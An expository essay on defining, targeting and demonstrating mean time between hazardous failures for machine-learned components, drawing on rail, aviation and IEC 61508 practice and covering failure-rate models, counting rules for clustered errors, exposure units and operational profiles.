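# Mean time between hazardous failures for learned decision systems: defining it, setting a target and demonstrating it

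## What mean time between hazardous failures means in rail, aviation and industrial safety

Mean time between hazardous failures is the expected operating time from one dangerous failure of a system to the next. Safety engineers use it, or the equivalent rate per hour, to state how often a train control system, an aircraft's flight controls or a chemical plant's emergency shutdown may fail in a way that could hurt someone. For the most serious failures, the limit is often about one per billion hours. Engineers developed these figures for relays, valves and circuit boards, and later had to apply them to software. They now have to do the same for components trained from data, such as a camera system that detects people on the track.

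### Failure, hazard and harm

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses "harm" to cover injury to people and damage to their health, property or the environment. A hazard comes earlier in the chain of events. The US rail rules in *Part 236* of the Code of Federal Regulations define it as "an existing or potential condition that can result in an accident". A signal that shows green while a train stands in the section ahead is a hazard, even if the next driver sees the train and brakes in time.

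A failure is the inability of something to do its job. The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024), guidance from an industry group concerned with the safety standard IEC 61508, reserves "fault" for a defect that may degrade a function without stopping it. A hazardous failure puts the whole system in a state from which harm can follow, so the green signal counts as one even if nobody gets hurt.

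Safety is a different property from reliability. Suppose that a train controller fails once every 10,000 hours, and that the design applies the brakes in 999 of every 1,000 failures. The mean time between failures is 10,000 hours, but the mean time between hazardous failures is ten million hours. Trains would often be delayed, but the controller would still be fairly safe. Adding self-checks could make it safer but less reliable, since each check is one more thing that can stop the train. The 61508 Association distinguishes a safe failure, which may trip the plant and cost money, from a dangerous failure, which leaves the safety function unable to act.

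A system that fails often can still be safe, but only if it has a safe state to enter when it fails. US rail rules require a product that detects a dangerous single failure to reach a "known safe state", which on a railway usually means a red signal or a stopped train. An aircraft in cruise has no equivalent of stopping, so for many of its functions the loss of the function is itself the hazard. A program can also be reliable but unsafe if it carries out a mistaken specification correctly every time.

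### The constant-rate model

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour, a mile, a flight or a demand on a shutdown system. The usual model assumes a constant rate, and The 61508 Association derives it from a population of identical units with no repairs or replacements.

Let n be the number still working at time t, and let failures occur in proportion to that number:

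dn/dt = −λn

The solution, starting from N units, is n = N·exp(−λt). Divide by N and the result is the probability that a single unit has had no failure by time t:

R(t) = exp(−λt)

The mean time to failure is the area under this survival curve, the integral of exp(−λt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/λ. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore corresponds to a mean of 10⁹ hours. The probability of failure by time t is 1 − exp(−λt). This is very close to λt when λt is small, so engineers can multiply a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by a ten-hour flight to get a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸.

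A constant failure rate is constant per surviving unit, so the total number of failures per hour falls as the population shrinks. The 61508 Association illustrates this with human deaths. If a person's chance of dying in any one year is about 0.02, adding it up over seventy years gives an impossible probability of 1.4. The sum is wrong because the yearly figure applies only to someone still alive at the start of the year.

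A constant λ also means that a unit that has run for ten years is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. Real components behave like this only in the middle of their lives. Manufacturing defects raise the failure rate early on, and insulation breakdown and metal fatigue raise it later, so a plot of the rate against age looks like a bathtub in cross-section. Manufacturers deal with early failures by stress-testing units before delivery, and with late ones by setting a design life, after which the operator replaces the unit. The constant-rate model applies to the period in between.

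This explains how a component can have a mean time between hazardous failures of 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, and a design life of twenty years. The billion hours expresses a small probability of hazardous failure per hour during the useful life, not how long any one unit will last. Over twenty years of continuous operation, about 175,000 hours, one unit has a roughly 1 in 5,700 chance of failing dangerously. Ten thousand units, each running 5,000 hours a year, would together produce one hazardous failure every twenty years on average. Even if a unit never aged, it would have a 37% chance of reaching the mean time, since exp(−1) is about 0.37. The 61508 Association says that the mean time "is not a meaningful measure" when it far exceeds the life of the system.

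The mean can also mislead when the rate varies. Suppose two identical units can each do the job alone, fail independently and are never repaired. The mean time until both have failed is 3/(2λ), only 50% longer than for a single unit. But if each unit's failure rate λ is 10⁻⁴ per hour, the second unit reduces the probability of losing the function during a ten-hour mission from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. Comparing the means therefore greatly understates the benefit of the second unit on such a mission. Taking the reciprocal of a rate to get a mean is valid only while the rate is constant, so it is usually safer to quote a rate or a probability over a stated period.

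### How each industry states the figure

The US Federal Railroad Administration has used the term "Mean Time to Hazardous Event" (MTTHE) since 2005. It means the average or expected time that a subsystem or component will operate before an unsafe failure. Strictly, MTTHE measures the time to a failure rather than between failures, but the two are equal when the failure rate is constant and full restoration follows each failure.

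Unusually, the rail rule's MTTHE test is comparative. A railroad that introduces a new signalling product may use a short form of risk assessment if the change brings no new hazards, makes no existing hazard more severe and leaves exposure to them unchanged. It must then show, with very little chance of error, that the new product's MTTHE is at least as long as that of the equipment it replaces. For parts with no fail-safe design, the Code of Federal Regulations allows the railroad to use a lower bound on the ordinary mean time between failures in place of MTTHE. This is conservative because it treats every failure as hazardous.

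Factories, refineries and many other industries work from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a factor of ten. For a function that operates continuously or often, the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour:

- SIL 1: from 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵
- SIL 2: from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶
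- SIL 3: from 10⁻⁸ up to 10⁻⁷
- SIL 4: from 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸

For a function that acts only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, the SIL depends instead on the average probability that the function will fail when needed. This ranges from between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ for SIL 1 to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ for SIL 4. The probability depends on both the hourly failure rate and how often the operator tests the function. If a shutdown valve develops hidden dangerous failures at 10⁻⁶ per hour and the operator tests it once a year, a failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The probability that the valve will fail when needed is about λT/2, where λ is the failure rate and T is the interval between tests. In this example it is 0.0044, which is in the band for SIL 2. Doubling the test interval would double this probability, even with the same valve and failure rate.

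Europe's common train control system, ETCS, has absolute limits on how often hazards may occur. ETCS supervises a train's speed and the distance it may travel, and its core hazard is that the train exceeds the safe speed or distance that ETCS has been given. *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), from the signalling manufacturers' consortium UNISIG, sets a "tolerable hazard rate" for this hazard of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the onboard equipment and another 10⁻⁹ per hour for the trackside equipment that the train passes on a reference journey. Lesser hazards have looser limits, such as 2×10⁻⁶ per hour for a wrong fixed text message on the driver's display and 2×10⁻² per hour for a false indication that the system is isolated.

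UNISIG's rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour excludes mistakes by drivers and signallers that ETCS was never designed to catch. It also excludes deliberate attacks on the radio link, which UNISIG treats qualitatively because "the rate of malicious attacks cannot be estimated". The rate therefore applies only to equipment and does not measure a passenger's total risk on the same journey, which is larger.

Civil aviation sets the permitted probability of a failure according to the severity of its effect. The current US guidance is the Federal Aviation Administration's circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which offers one acceptable means of compliance and supplements engineering judgment. Certification of large aeroplanes uses the following scale.

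| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

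The European regulator has applied both ends of the scale to new kinds of aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures in the more demanding category of vertical take-off aircraft, and 10⁻³ for minor failures.

MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an article on a private mathematics site that cites a draft of the FAA circular, explains where the figure of one in a billion per flight hour came from. The original intent was that any given system failure should have less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophic accident in ten million flight hours, and one hundredth divided by ten million is 10⁻⁹. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* describes the probability "per flight hour" as the mean probability per flight over the aeroplane's life, divided by the average length of a flight, so even the probability of a failure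 that can only matter during landing is spread over every hour in the air.

These industries measure closely related things under different names, and two of the terms are easy to misread. In aviation, "hazardous" is the second-worst severity class, with its own limit of 10⁻⁷, but in the general sense a catastrophic failure is hazardous too. In European rail, "hazard rate" means how often a hazard arises, whereas in a statistics textbook it means the failure rate of the survivors, λ, for any kind of failure.

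### Random failures and design faults

Random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint or a memory bit flipped by an alpha particle, cannot be predicted for any one unit, but across thousands of units they occur steadily enough for engineers to estimate a rate. A systematic failure results from a human mistake, which the US rail rules trace to the specification, the design, the code, the installation or a later modification. Every copy has the mistake from the first day, so replacing a unit with a spare does not help, but correcting the mistake removes it permanently.

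The constant-rate model applies to random hardware failures, which can be counted, though the data are imperfect. The 61508 Association notes that industrial databases of component failures tend to include more than random hardware failures, and that rates for similar components can differ by a factor of three either side of the norm, depending on where they are installed.

For software, the standards mostly rely on development process. IEC 61508 attaches both a target rate and a set of development techniques to each integrity level, and UNISIG likewise pairs its hazard rates with a SIL 4 process. The pairing is a convention, since following the SIL 4 process does not measure how often a supplier's software fails. The US rail rule also combines a rate with a process. The railroad must calculate one MTTHE for hardware and software together, but the rule's software section calls for a demonstration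 that all defects have been "identified and corrected by process with a high degree of confidence".

Aviation makes the separation openly. Analysts give failure rates to the hardware and combine them into a probability for the failure condition. Software gets a development assurance level, a grade of rigour that runs from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophic failure, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, tests at level C must execute every statement in the code. At level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. None of this yields a failure probability, and the calculation that arrives at 10⁻⁹ for the aircraft normally contains no number for software error. (Complex electronic hardware also gets an assurance level, for its design mistakes, on top of the failure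 rates of its parts.)

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, explain the principle behind this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software does not wear out or break. Its faults are there from the start, and in that sense it "is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification", so a probability of failure does not seem to apply to it. There is also a practical reason, which is that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA similarly exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from the probability analysis, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation to determine the probabilities. It asks for particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead.

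### Does software fail at a rate?

It does, on the opposing view, because the faults stay put while the inputs that trigger them arrive by chance. Butler and Finelli themselves supply the derivation, immediately after the remark about correct and incorrect programs. Let each input have the same probability p of producing an error, independently of the others. The probability of at least one failure in n inputs is then

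1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the program receives K inputs per hour, n equals Kt, and for small p the expression is very close to 1 − exp(−Kpt). This is the same formula as for a relay with a constant failure rate λ = Kp. A deterministic program that receives unpredictable inputs therefore behaves, from the outside, like a component with a constant failure rate. For example, if a flight control program reads ten inputs a second and its probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹, p can be no more than 2.78×10⁻¹⁵.

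Daniels and Tudor (2022) dispute this argument in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, objecting to the use of techniques made for random hardware failures to predict software failures. They observe that practising engineers have long been suspicious of the idea, and that IEC 61508 accepted such techniques while DO-178C rejected them. Littlewood and Strigini responded in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, as did Ladkin (2022) in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure each time, like repeated tosses of one biased coin. Ladkin replies that Daniels and Tudor's examples do not meet the conditions for such a process and so cannot count against the method.

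That seems a fair answer to the examples, but the conditions are still hard to meet. In a control loop that runs ten times a second, failures are not independent, because each input is nearly the same as the one before. If one triggers an error, the next probably will too, so failures come in bursts. An engineer can often fix this by counting whole flights or whole encounters instead of single cycles. It is harder to keep p constant, because p depends on where the program runs as well as on the program itself. For example, a navigation program that mishandles negative altitudes would never fail from this fault in a fleet that never visits an airport below sea level, but the same code might fail on every flight of a route that ends at one.

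Whether software in use has a failure rate at all is a separate dispute from whether anybody can measure that rate when the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Given a stable environment, the derivation makes it hard to deny that the rate exists. Butler and Finelli agree that it exists but say it can't be measured at that target. Aviation's use of assurance levels needs only their claim about measurement to make sense.

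A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules, together with the processing needed to run it. In the National Academies volume's example of supervised learning, each training image has a label such as "pedestrian", and the learning algorithm fits a mapping from images to labels that the component then applies to new images. Once engineers freeze the trained component, it does not wear out, like any other software. Its errors are systematic, so the same image usually produces the same mistake in every copy. But nobody wrote a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so a reviewer has none to check line by line against a specification, and much of the rigorous checking that an assurance level represents cannot be applied. Some errors involve no malfunction, and a separate road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, deals with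 systems that work as intended but encounter situations beyond their capability. A failure rate for a learned component can therefore rest mainly on the random arrival of inputs, and p becomes an average over the scenes the camera happens to record.

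## Deciding what counts as a hazardous failure of a learned component

A learned component fails when it receives an input from its failure region, the set of inputs for which it gives a wrong output. A frozen component repeats its mistakes whenever it receives the same input, so when a camera system misses a pedestrian, the flaw was already there and the car happened to drive into a scene that exposed it.

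Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, turns this into a probability. Let Pr(x) be the probability that input x arrives in use. Let 1(x) equal 1 if the component's output for x is wrong, and 0 if it is right. Then, summing over every possible input,

P(failure) = Σ 1(x)·Pr(x)

Training fixes 1(x) for every input, so the only randomness comes from Pr(x), which describes the environment rather than the component. Suppose a component fails on every image of a person carrying an umbrella at dusk and on no others, and one image in 50,000 shows such a person. Its failure probability is 2×10⁻⁵ per image, but it would be zero in a fleet that runs only at noon.

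For a component that answers yes or no, Pai proves that this probability equals the generalisation error, which is the expected error rate on new inputs when every mistake counts equally. Developers already estimate this error from test data. The account assumes that the component stops learning before it enters service and keeps no memory of earlier inputs. If the component carries information from one frame to the next, x must represent the whole sequence of images.

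### The correct-answer problem

The formula needs a correct answer for every input. Pai assumes a true function that supplies one but notes that it is usually unknown. Burton (2022) writes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that specifying the correct output for every input is infeasible in all but the most trivial applications. He therefore states safety as a set of constraints that require the output to satisfy certain guarantees whenever the input satisfies certain assumptions about the operating conditions. The guarantees may allow small deviations from the truth.

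The guarantees must be specific enough to test. Burton gives "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of one that is too vague. The developer must also say what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the system has to detect one, how much of the person another object may hide, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate.

Until somebody decides these things, 1(x) has no value for some inputs and the failure probability is undefined. In practice, testers use labels from human annotators instead, so they measure how often the component disagrees with the annotators. Suppose the annotators mislabel 1 image in 200 and the component is wrong on 1 in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two will disagree on about 6 images in 1,000, six times the true error rate. The test can also undercount errors. If the annotators tended to overlook people in wheelchairs, and the component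 learned to do the same from their labels, the test would record no failure when the component missed someone in a wheelchair.

Competent annotators sometimes disagree about the image itself, for example when only a child's hand shows from behind a parked van. A majority vote would hide the fact that some of them saw a child, so for a safety figure it seems better to ask what the vehicle should do. If a reasonable person could see a child there, the vehicle should slow down, and an output that lets it carry on at full speed counts as wrong. This rule would cause some needless braking, so the developer has to say how much doubt is enough to require slowing down.

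The National Academies volume gives a similar example, in which a vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The vehicle should slow down and move closer until the system can identify it. "Uncertain" may be the best output for such an image, but a test that accepts only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" cannot score it. The volume also recommends that several teams write the requirements independently, since good agreement between them suggests that the requirements are valid. If the teams disagree, the developer learns before testing starts which failures still need a definition.

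### From a wrong output to harm

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, distinguish an error, which is a wrong answer, from a failure, in which the component completely loses the ability to perform its function. A failure may lead to a hazard, and a hazard to harm. Pai, by contrast, calls every wrong response of the model a failure. A count of "failures" is therefore ambiguous unless its author defines the term.

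In Burton's account, a condition in the scene, such as low sun, exposes a weakness in the trained model, and the model gives a wrong output. Later processing, such as a plausibility check, may catch it. If it doesn't, the wrong output can lead to an unsafe action.

Pai's own example shows how wrong outputs can add up to a component failure. A proposed aircraft system looks for no-entry signs during taxiing and alerts the crew. It examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least 6 of them, so the component fails only when it misses the sign in seven or more images. If each image had a 10% chance of a miss, independently of the others, the component would fail on about one sign in 20,000. However, successive frames show almost the same scene, and Pai acknowledges that they are not independent. In the extreme case, where all 12 images succeed or fail together,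 the component would fail on one sign in ten, which is 2,000 times as often for the same error rate per image.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in the road 60 metres ahead. Its camera runs at 10 frames a second and misses the pedestrian for the next 3 seconds, which produces 30 wrong outputs. In that time the car covers about 42 metres, leaving 18, but it needs about 21 metres to stop, allowing half a second to respond and hard braking at 7 m/s². The car is now in a state from which harm can follow, so the 30 wrong outputs count as one hazardous failure, even if the pedestrian jumps clear. If the car were parked, they would not count as a hazardous failure.

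If these were the only mistakes in an hour of driving, there would be one wrong output every two minutes on average, but only one hazardous failure. Thirty single misses scattered over the hour would give the same error rate per frame, 30 in 36,000, but probably no hazardous failure, because tracking software can bridge a gap of a tenth of a second. Burton notes that later processing may filter out scattered errors, but that consecutive ones are harder to detect.

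The formula for failure probability needs two changes to cover hazardous failures. First, x must stand for a whole situation, including the recent images and the vehicle's speed and distance from other people. Second, the indicator 1(x) must equal 1 when the system enters a hazardous state, rather than when a single output is wrong. Kaindl and Kramer also include the operational situation in the analysis, and compare it to temperature, which changes the failure probability of hardware.

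### A counting rule for clustered errors

For a pedestrian detector, Burton proposes the criterion that the system must correctly detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of N images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. This works well as a pass mark but badly for counting failures. If N is 10 and one detection is enough, the 3-second gap contains 21 failed sequences if they may overlap and three if they may not, although the car put the pedestrian in danger only once.

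It is better to count one hazardous failure each time the component's outputs take the whole system from a safe state into a hazardous one, and to count another only after the system has stayed safe for a stated recovery time.

Suppose the camera detects the pedestrian in a single frame halfway through the 3 seconds. Counting unbroken runs of misses would now give two failures. Under the rule there is still only one, because the single detection did not make the car brake and the car entered the hazardous state only once.

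A harder case is a car following someone walking along a narrow lane. The camera stops detecting the walker, and the car gets too close to stop in time. Then the camera detects the walker again, and the car brakes and drops back to a safe distance. Two seconds later, the camera has lost the walker again and the car is too close again. This counts as two hazardous failures if the recovery time is one second, but as one if it is five seconds.

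The rule settles this case only because someone chose a recovery time, and that choice is partly arbitrary. A longer time suits calculations that treat failures as independent, since two lapses involving the same pedestrian in the same light probably have the same cause. It also makes the record look better by merging more lapses into single failures. The developer should therefore fix the time before seeing any results and publish the number of separate entries alongside the merged count.

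If the component misses two pedestrians an hour apart on different streets, the misses count as separate failures, even if both pedestrians wore dark coats and the cause was the same.

### The limits of failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and work out what would follow. The method suits a relay, which can stick open or closed. It is also somewhat useful for a learned component, because there are only a few types of wrong output. Burton's table for a pedestrian detector lists errors such as missed pedestrians and false alarms, with likely causes and countermeasures. For some misses, the countermeasure is to compare the camera's output with data from another sensor.

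Engineers cannot list the inputs that will produce these errors. There are more than 10^24,000 possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, and no known rule picks out the ones in the failure region. The National Academies volume describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. An engineer checking that system part by part would have had no reason to list "dog in snow", since no part was faulty.

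*Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, points out that no method of hazard analysis guarantees a complete list. If an engineer leaves out a way for a relay to fail, a colleague might catch the oversight. But for a learned component of any complexity, the list of failing inputs will always be incomplete, however careful the engineer.

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) proposes a classification to use alongside FMEA. It sorts outputs by how they contribute to a hazard, using four modes based on whether the output is accurate and whether it is expected. An output is expected if the requirements and earlier validation would lead an engineer to anticipate it.

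| Hazard contribution mode | Example from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system correctly measures its distance from old lane markings that no longer apply, and the car leaves its lane |
| Expected, with error | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts across it |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone trained to maximise a reward banks left to avoid an oncoming aircraft, when the rules of the air require both to bank right |
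| Unexpected, with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

The accurate modes are the most useful addition because they lie outside the failure region, so a search for wrong outputs would miss them. Smith and colleagues treat the accuracy limit and the safety limit as separate. For example, an estimate of lane position might be within its permitted error of 10 centimetres on a road so narrow that safety requires an error of no more than 5 centimetres. The drone also illustrates the correct-answer problem. Its developers had no list of correct manoeuvres to compare its behaviour with, only the reward, and banking left maximised the reward.

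Whether an output was expected affects the remedy. Better data and testing can prevent many of the expected hazards, but handling the unexpected ones depends more on detection and recovery while the system is running. Smith and colleagues do not claim that their scheme is complete. It helps engineers sort hazards they have imagined or encountered, but not find the rest of the failure region.

### Harm without a malfunction

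Several of the hazards in the table involve no malfunction in the ordinary sense. For road vehicles, these come under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards caused by a function's inadequate specification or performance. The specification would be inadequate if it doesn't account for old markings in lane keeping, and the performance would be inadequate if a detector misses people in dark coats at night. The standard also covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but it excludes cyberattacks. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults.

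Whether hazards caused by insufficient performance are included has a large effect on the count. Suppose a company logs a hazardous failure only when something malfunctions. Its cars could hit pedestrians every month and the camera system would still have a perfect record, because the chip and the code had worked as designed. The published figure would be little more than the failure rate of the hardware. A mean time between hazardous failures for a learned component has to include hazards caused by insufficient performance, which will usually be most of them.

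ISO has separate clauses for the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios. An unknown scenario can easily arise inside the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. If the domain is city streets in dry daylight, for example, a new type of electric scooter could create one. The National Academies volume calls such environments "open worlds" because new objects keep appearing in them even when every stated condition holds.

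A collision with the scooter counts as a hazardous failure, even if the scooter was of a new kind, because it was dry and light and the car was on a city street, all of which is within the domain. A developer who wants to exclude new vehicles must do so beforehand and give the car some means of recognising them. Novelty detectors do this imperfectly. As the National Academies volume explains, a network tends to learn only the features that its training task required, so the detector may miss an object that is new in some other respect. If the detector raises an alarm and the car stops safely, the passengers lose some time but there is no hazardous failure.

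### Choosing the severity threshold

The definition also needs a threshold for how dangerous a state must be before it counts. If the pedestrian in the 3-second miss is instead 75 metres away when the miss begins, the car is about 33 metres from her when it ends. The car can still stop in time by braking hard, which takes 21 metres, but not by braking gently at 3 m/s², which takes about 39. This event counts if "hazardous" means that only harsh braking can prevent a collision, but not if it means that the car can no longer stop in time.

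A low severity threshold produces more events, so a test yields usable numbers sooner. But somebody then has to show how often those events lead to injuries, and that proportion may change with the next version of the software. Events above a high threshold are closer to the harm people care about, but none may occur for years. The definition should also specify whether braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there counts, since the vehicle behind may hit the car from behind.

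The severity of an error depends on the component's job. In Pai's aircraft example, a missing alert is only a minor failure condition, with an allowed probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because the pilots are looking for the signs themselves and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. If the same detector could apply the brakes without the pilots, its errors would need a new assessment. A failure rate measured for a detector in an advisory role does not apply to one that controls the vehicle, even if every output is the same.

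### Can the hazard be defined without the component?

Many safety engineers would object that most of this analysis should start with the whole system instead of the model. Safety is a property of the whole system, as *Safety* argues, and a model by itself cannot be unsafe. Accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, and engineers can build a safe system from unreliable parts. The chapter borrows Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. Adding a relief valve improves safety more than thickening the walls, even if the tank with the valve has thinner walls.

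On this view, engineers should define the hazard directly. In the chapter's example, the hazard is a delivery robot going too fast while not recognising pedestrians. Engineers can count how often the robot enters that state without listing the ways its camera might fail.

This argument is right about the definition, and the counting rule above already follows it. It also makes the correct-answer problem much smaller, because nobody has to decide whether a person on a poster is a pedestrian, only whether somebody was in the robot's path. But showing that the robot failed to recognise a pedestrian still requires an independent record that the pedestrian was there, and the robot's own log won't contain one.

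The objection is less convincing as a reason to ignore component errors. If the robot hits someone, the cause may be the camera or the brakes, and engineers cannot tell which to fix from a count of hazardous states. The count also applies only to one robot at one range of speeds, so engineers would have to start a new count for a faster robot. Wrong outputs are far more common than hazardous states, so they provide some evidence about the component long before enough hazards have occurred to estimate a rate. *Safety* itself tells engineers to ask how each model's predictions may be wrong and what hazards could result.

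Using that evidence requires a way to calculate the probability of a hazard from component errors. Kaindl and Kramer propose a method that uses an upper bound on a classifier's error rate, and the result must not exceed the system's tolerable hazard rate. They concede that the theoretical bounds available for deep networks are still orders of magnitude away from measured error rates. For now, it makes sense to define and count hazardous failures at the level of the whole system, and to record the component's wrong outputs separately, with the speed and distance at which each one occurred.

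## Choosing the unit of exposure and describing the operating conditions

The rate of hazardous failures is their number divided by exposure, the amount of use in which they could have happened. Exposure can be measured in hours, miles, flights, demands or single decisions, and the same component can look much better in one unit than in another. The rate also depends on the conditions of use, because a learned component fails only when it receives an input from its failure region. The developer therefore has to work out how often each kind of input occurs.

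### Hours, miles, flights, demands and decisions

Hours are a suitable unit for a continuous control function, such as keeping a car in its lane or an aircraft level. A failure at any moment can cause harm, so the chance of harm grows with operating time.

Demands are a suitable unit of exposure for a function that acts rarely. An obstacle detector can miss an obstacle only when there is one, and many hours of driving may pass without any. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian detector that fails on one obstacle in 1,000. It fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it might meet an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, with one obstacle an hour. The hourly rates differ by a factor of 60, although the detector is the same. The rate per demand describes the detector better, but an engineer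 has to multiply it by the number of demands per hour before comparing it with an hourly safety target.

A pedestrian detector may need two units of exposure. It makes sense to count misses per pedestrian, because the detector can miss one only when one is present, and false alarms per hour, because it can make the car brake for a nonexistent pedestrian at any time. Most false alarms do no harm, though. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculate in *MTBF Model for AVs* that at 130 km/h a one-second false alarm can cause a severe collision only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away.

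The flight is a suitable unit of exposure for a hazard that arises in only one phase of the journey. If a vision system for landing fails dangerously on one landing in ten million, its dangerous failure rate is 5×10⁻⁸ per flight hour for an airline whose flights last two hours, and 10⁻⁸ for one whose flights last ten. Passengers on both airlines face the same risk at each landing, even though the hourly rate makes the long-haul airline's system look five times as safe.

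Miles are convenient for comparing a car with human drivers, but the number of miles between failures depends on the car's speed. A car with one hazardous failure every million hours has one every 20 million miles in traffic at 20 mph and one every 60 million miles on a motorway at 60 mph.

In general, the best unit is the one in which the rate changes least when the pattern of use changes. The developer should publish the conversion factor with it, such as the average speed, the length of a flight or the number of demands per hour. For a software agent, the natural unit may be a whole run or task.

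### From errors per input to failures per hour

Developers usually measure errors per decision, such as the proportion of images that a detector gets wrong. Multiplying this error probability, p, by the number of inputs per hour, K, gives the hourly error rate, λ = Kp.

Butler and Finelli give 10 to 100 cycles a second as a common speed for real-time software. At 10 inputs a second, K is 36,000 per hour. If p is 10⁻⁶, or one wrong output per million inputs, the system produces 0.036 wrong outputs per hour, and the mean time between them is 1/0.036, or about 28 hours of continuous operation.

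An hourly limit can also be converted to a limit per input. Under the same hourly limit, a program that reads one input a minute may have an error probability per input 600 times as high as one that reads ten a second. This dependence on input rate is a reason to distrust single frames as a unit. Halving a camera's frame rate would halve its calculated failures per hour without making the car safer.

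The mean of 28 hours treats each wrong output as a separate failure, which is reasonable only if errors are independent. Successive images from a camera are nearly identical, so errors tend to come in runs. If there is a 90% chance that a wrong output will be followed by another, the average run is ten outputs long. With p still at 10⁻⁶, the average number of wrong outputs per hour is unchanged, but the mean time between runs is about 280 hours.

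| Event counted | Mean time between events if errors are independent | Mean time if errors come in runs |
|---|---|---|
| A run of any length, including a single error | 28 hours | 280 hours |
| A run of at least 2 wrong outputs | 28 million hours | 310 hours |
| A run of at least 30 wrong outputs (3 seconds) | Effectively never | 5,900 hours |

Correlation can therefore move the figure in either direction. If a single wrong output can create a hazard, assuming independence makes the system look ten times worse than it is. If the hazard requires three seconds of misses, the same assumption makes the system look almost perfectly safe when the real mean is 5,900 hours. The second mistake is the dangerous one and the more likely one for a vehicle whose software can bridge a short gap in detection.

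*The missing link* (2021), a safety argument for perception in automated driving, uses a "linking expression" to bound the probability of a dangerous sequence, based on the probabilities of error patterns in single frames. For example, if the system repeatedly puts an oncoming car in the wrong place, it may misjudge the car's speed and turn left in front of it. The expression can differ between conditions, which seems right because fog that hides a car in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

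The conversion also assumes that p stays constant. Butler and Finelli warn that if p varied, engineers would have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, which would take even more testing. For a learned component, p varies mainly with the scene, so the next step is to find out how often each kind of scene occurs.

### Estimating the operational profile

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs or situations that a system encounters in use. It describes how often each one occurs within the operational design domain, which only sets the limits. The domains for two bus routes might both include rain and darkness, but one route might run mostly at noon and the other mostly at night.

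One way to estimate the profile is from recordings. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded input with a small hump of probability and adds up the humps. Inputs that resemble many recorded ones therefore get a high probability. They divide the space of inputs into small cells and calculate

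P(failure) = Σ wᵢ·pᵢ

where wᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and pᵢ is the probability of an error within that cell. They tried this on a simple classifier whose inputs were points in a square. The weighted error probability was 0.0049, but giving every cell equal weight produced only 0.0030, because the classifier was worse in the places where inputs were more common.

Estimating the profile is harder for images, because a recording can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. For a simulated underwater robot, Dong and colleagues compressed each colour image of 256 by 256 pixels to eight numbers and estimated the profile from those. Unlabelled camera footage is enough for this purpose, but it must come from ordinary use. Developers often collect training data in equal amounts for each category so that the component learns them all, and a profile estimated from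 such data would reflect that choice rather than how often each category occurs in use.

Engineers can also build the profile from a description of the environment, as Wiesbrock (2026) does for automatic trains in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. The engineer first lists what can appear on or near the track, such as signals, vehicles and weather, and divides each property into classes, such as strong or weak wind. Each combination of classes is a type of situation that needs a probability. There are too many combinations to assign probabilities by hand, so the engineer supplies only the overall frequency of each property and describes how the properties depend on one another.

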